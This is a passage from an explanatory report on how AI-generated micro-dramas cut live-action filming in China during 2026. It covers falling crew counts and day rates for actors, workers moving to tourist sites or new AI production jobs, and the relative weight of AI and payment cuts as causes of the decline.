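| Crews at work, Hengdian | 150 (August 2025) | 33 (May 2026) | Huxiu |
| New live-action titles on Douyin in a month | 5,161 (February 2026) | 1,000 to 2,000 (June 2026) | Yicai, from DataEye |
| Titles a month at Zhoutu Culture, Zhengzhou | Up to 200 (at the peak) | About 30 (July 2026) | Sixth Tone |
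| Crews at one base in Xi'an | Seven or eight (busy periods of 2025) | Two (March 2026) | Ma Jichao |

The last two rows describe single businesses, which reporters may have chosen because they were in trouble. Still, all five rows show a fall of more than 60%.

Huxiu and Yicai both report that the number of new micro-drama crews at Hengdian fell by at least half from a year earlier, but this figure is less reliable. Hengdian received 4,016 new crews in 2025 and 1,499 in the first five months of 2026. *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy* (Zhao Ruinan, 2026) reports that only a little over 2,300 had arrived by the end of July 2025. Even if all of them had arrived by the end of May, the fall would be about 35%. If they had arrived at an even pace over the seven months, it would be about 9%. January 2026 was still busy, so "half" probably describes the weeks after the Spring Festival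 holiday in mid-February.

In Zhengzhou, Zhoutu cut its full-time staff from more than 500 to about 200, closed the canteen and sold three luxury cars it had used as props. A reporter whose account Huxiu republished found the Dazhi base, which has more than 50 sets, silent in September. A cleaner said it had closed for a fire inspection. The Xi'an base offered about 40% off the rent to customers who signed an annual agreement, but less than half of its March schedule was booked.

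People working in Hengdian disagreed about whether live-action filming was recovering. One actress there said it had been picking up since June, according to *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), from China National Radio's 央广网. On 1 July, the video outlet 白鹿视频 asked people on one Hengdian set about business. The actor said it was slowly warming up, but the producer called it bleak, and the October count supports the producer.

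Sixth Tone also reports that live-action output rebounded in the second quarter, when AI made up 64% of releases by the Netcasting Association's count. That figure and the association's 95% for the first quarter give about 75% for the half-year, very close to TechNode's figures, so the rebound appears to come from the same data series that conflicts with the regulator's totals. If that series is right, producers released some 86,000 titles without AI in three months, more than twice the output of all kinds in 2025. DataEye's figures for Douyin show live action falling over the same period, and its research head, Liu Zun, told Yicai that some of the titles released in April and May were old stock.

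### What a day on set pays

The Peking University study gives actors' day rates for 2025. The 2026 rates come from individual workers and local reports, so they are examples, not averages.

| Job | Day rate in 2025 (yuan) | Examples from 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading actor | 20,000–30,000 for the top names | 300 offered for some leading roles |
| Supporting actor | 600–1,500 | 800, down from 1,500 |
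| Featured actor, with a small part | 200–600 | 300, down from 600 |
| Extra | 80–150 | 90 in Hengdian, 110 in Zhengzhou |
| Director | 5,000–6,000 (one director in Hengdian) | 2,000–3,000 (the same director) |

*Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*, an August CNN report by McCarthy and Jiang, describes an offer of 300 yuan for a lead role. Such roles had previously paid thousands.

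Extras' pay rates have fallen least because they were already so low, but extras are getting fewer days of work. Shi, a 22-year-old in Zhengzhou, used to earn close to 10,000 yuan a month as an extra and in small speaking parts. When Sixth Tone met him, he had worked once in ten days. In Hengdian, Li Jiao'e was getting work on four dramas a month in 2025 but had none in March until a leading platform's production hired her at the end of the month.

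Better-paid actors lost work and income. Luo Haoyu, who had been on set for up to 28 days a month, worked 20 days in the three months after Spring Festival, and his monthly income fell from about 20,000 yuan to 5,000. Junlin, a 24-year-old who plays assassins in Hengdian, worked seven days in June, compared with 25 a month in the spring. Some actors, like her, stayed busy for months after others had run out of work.

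Counts of crews also don't capture the work lost on dramas that are still filmed. In July Li Jun was filming a 100-minute serial in three days with a core crew of about 30. A year earlier, she said, a similar one took seven or eight days and about ten more people, who handled stunts and effects. Each counts as one live-action drama, but the work fell from roughly 300 person-days to 90. When the hero falls from the sky, the actor now lies on a stone table in front of a green screen for half an hour, and AI fills in the scenery. Production teams at Hengdian were already using AI to generate armies for battle scenes in December 2025 (China Daily, 2026), which removes work for extras even when a serial is filmed.

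Unpaid wages were already a problem before the slump. A production company disappeared owing Shi 800 yuan for work in December 2025, and he knew his recruiter only by a WeChat nickname. In the dispute over late payments from Hongguo, which DoNews reported in April, people were owed an average of about 4,200 yuan each, which would be about 38 days' pay for an extra earning 110 yuan a day.

### Yin Jiaxuan and the tourist sites

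Yin Jiaxuan, 25, played characters at tourist attractions before he entered micro-dramas in mid-2024. For a while he went straight from one production to the next. He told Jiang that by November 2026 he was doing more work at attractions and in live shows again. He said some attractions prefer actors with screen experience because they respond better when a visitor does something unexpected.

Yin had the advantage of already knowing the trade. 央广网 reported that large numbers of actors in Hengdian queued every day in June to interview for character roles at the attractions.

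In August, Hengdian also began selling acting experiences to individual visitors. For 388 yuan, a tourist can put on a costume, play a famous palace scene under a professional director and take home a short film. Staff actors fill the other parts if the customer hasn't brought enough friends. On the busiest day of the October holiday, there were 70 or 80 bookings and shoots, with five or six directors working. At the advertised price, that day brought in at most about 31,000 yuan, while even Li Jun's cheap serial had a budget of 200,000. Orders fell to a little over ten on most days in October and dropped again in November.

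Others left film work, at least for a time. Liu Yuzhan, 29, who has a mortgage, now delivers food between roles. A Hengdian producer, Shangguan Yunhao, opened a dumpling shop. Xu Peng had appeared in nearly ten micro-dramas between July 2025 and Spring Festival and expected two more, but the company cut most of its live-action projects and turned several of the scripts into AI dramas. He went back to his home town in Shandong and sold vegetables at local markets, as Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2026) reported. He got a few offers but declined them because their low budgets made him worry about the quality.

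Actors can also license their faces, which Yin would consider doing. Companies were paying 100 to 1,500 yuan for permanent rights, according to 央广网. The highest price equals five days' pay for featured actors, who now earn 300 yuan a day.

### Jobs in AI production

AI dramas also create jobs, but few of them involve acting. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* describes Qidian Interactive, which opened a base in Wuxi in April and hired more than 50 people within a month, nearly half of them new graduates. Each drama takes three groups of one or two people and a team leader, who usually has experience in film, animation or advertising.

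Directors have found it easiest to move into AI production. Zhoutu offered many of its directors AI work at about 30% less pay. Li Jun, one of those directors, learned the job in a day or two but refused it because she wanted to work with actors, cameras and lights. Eight of the ten or so directors around her accepted. Editors can also transfer their skills, but camera and lighting teams that tried AI production gave it up because they worked too slowly, according to Huxiu. Writers may have more to do on each script. Wu Yuming, a screenwriter, told Xinmin Weekly that a script that takes 50,000 Chinese characters for live action needs about 80,000 for AI, because it must describe things that everyone on a film set can see.

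Many newcomers had never worked in film. The six people behind *Chixie Ru Song*, the serial about Song dynasty soldiers, include a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). In *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026), the three people behind the mystery series *The Inverse Zone*, all born after 2000, say they could never have afforded to film it.

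A very rough estimate is that the 517,000 or so AI dramas released from January to October took between 6 million and 18 million person-days to make. The low figure assumes that Qidian still had about 50 employees in June, when it was finishing four or five dramas a day, which works out to about 11 person-days each. The high figure is based on a company that McCarthy and Jiang interviewed, which needed five people for about a week, or 35 person-days, to make a longer drama. If live-action work fell by two-thirds everywhere, as filming did in Hengdian, about 20 million person-days would have been lost over the same ten months.

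By this estimate, AI production replaced anywhere from less than a third to nearly all of the lost working time. Each end of the range is based on a single company, and the cheapest titles may take less work than either company's. Still, the estimate suggests that total employment has fallen less than the empty sets alone would indicate. Actors and lighting technicians benefit little, because most of the new work goes to other people.

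The new jobs aren't secure either. Tan Chen is a 21-year-old student who runs an AI studio in Jinan, and the price for his work has fallen from 1,000 yuan a minute to as little as 150. Chen Hao, who spent nearly ten years in visual effects, is building software at Qidian that would let one employee make a whole drama, and he expects it may replace him as well.

### How much of the decline AI explains

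Yin doesn't blame AI alone. He told Jiang that investment in film and television had shrunk, fewer productions were starting and platforms had changed their policies. Caixin also mentions falling investment in Hengdian, though neither source gives a figure. Pan Wei, a producer who has opened an AI company, told Xinmin Weekly that some decline was normal after such rapid growth.

Live action had become expensive. Zhang Pengfei, a partner in a Zhengzhou production company, said the cost of a serial had risen from 200,000 yuan in the early days to as much as 1.5 million in 2025. After appearing in a hit, an ordinary actor could raise their daily rate from 8,000 yuan to 16,000 within a week. Meanwhile, the revenue share for a title with a popularity score of 50 million fell from at least 1 million yuan to between 400,000 and 600,000, according to Huxiu. A company that spent 1.5 million yuan on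 such a title would lose money even without competition from AI video.

The causes of the decline in filming are hard to separate because they overlapped. In February, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, Hongguo began withdrawing guaranteed payments from smaller producers, and many crews were on holiday. A Hengdian director told Yicai that some producers had been delaying projects since late 2025 because they had heard about AI and wanted to see what happened.

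A survey of cancelled projects would provide the most direct evidence. If a company remade the script with AI, as happened to some of Xu Peng's, the work was lost to AI. If it dropped the story because nobody would finance it, lack of funding is the better explanation. Monthly counts of crews on films and full-length series would also help, because AI micro-dramas compete much less with those productions. A similar fall in those counts would point to a general shortage of investment. Researchers could also compare producers who lost a guarantee with those who never had one.

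Two comparisons suggest that payment cuts don't fully explain the decline in filming. In Los Angeles, where crews film micro-dramas mainly for overseas apps, monthly shoots fell from 30 or 40 to about eight, according to Huxiu. Hongguo's guarantees are unlikely to have paid for those shoots, so the fall probably had another cause, and AI is the obvious candidate. In China, Douyin Group promised more than 1.5 billion yuan for live action in May, but in October Hengdian still had only a third as many crews as a year earlier. If payment cuts had been the main problem, the recovery should have been stronger, although much of the new money was meant for fewer, more expensive titles.

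AI therefore looks like the main reason the work has not come back, while the payment cuts explain why it stopped so suddenly. Cheap AI titles also made it easier for Hongguo to cut payments, so there is little point in dividing the blame exactly.

### Who is easiest to replace

The best-known actors are the safest. One company in Xinmin Weekly's report planned to film about five live-action titles a month, each with only leading actors and a budget of 1 million to 1.5 million yuan. It planned to finance its AI projects with the profits. The magazine found that AI first replaced mid-budget titles. Wei Qintao, who oversees quality at Hongguo, said that mid-level actors, costume and make-up workers, lighting technicians and camera operators faced uncertainty. He also said that worries about live action were exaggerated and that it remained the app's core market.

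Very cheap live action may survive as well. Zhoutu can film a family quarrel in a village for less than 50,000 yuan, and its founder, Wang Huan, thinks AI's advantage is in fantasy scenes, such as immortals arguing in the sky. Such low-budget productions keep some supporting actors and extras in work, but the jobs are short and poorly paid.

Zhang Peng, the cultural researcher, thinks AI changes the division of labour more than it replaces performers, and some productions fit this view. A company in Hangzhou still films its actors for five or six days, then spends 15 to 30 days adding settings and effects with AI. This saves nearly 60% of the cost of effects and locations, but set builders lose their work.

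AI lifelike dramas use no actors. Huang, a 26-year-old who moved from live action to AI dramas in Shanghai, said that actors used to bring their own understanding to a scene, whereas now one or two people make almost every decision. She directs, generates and edits scenes, and the actors who would have played them lose the work.

It is also uncertain whether each form will keep its own audience, as Yin hopes. Shi now prefers AI comic dramas to live-action ones. Oksana, a 26-year-old actor who has lost almost all her work, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that she was obsessed with AI dramas and fell asleep listening to them (republished by ChinaTechNews as *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head*, 2026). Junlin believes that AI can't replace real people in general, but says "it might be able to replace me".

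### What actors' associations do

In April, the performers' committee called on producers to get consent before using an actor's face or voice. Requiring consent protects actors from unpaid copying, but a producer can comply without hiring any actors by using AI to invent a face.

Local associations concentrate on finding work for their members. The one in Guangfeng, a filming centre in Jiangxi province, has more than 1,000 registered actors, most of them local. Its head, Rao Wenhua, told Zhao Ruinan that the association matches actors with crews, gives free training and helps in labour disputes. The actors' guild in Hengdian recruits and grades performers for the studios. Reports on these bodies do not mention any demands for a minimum number of human roles, a minimum day rate or compensation for work lost to AI.

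Before the slump, the Peking University researchers had proposed that industry associations or platforms introduce standard contracts, recommended pay rates and a way to settle disputes. They also proposed social insurance that continues when someone moves between productions. With a written contract, Shi would at least have known whom to ask for his 800 yuan, though these measures wouldn't bring back the filming.
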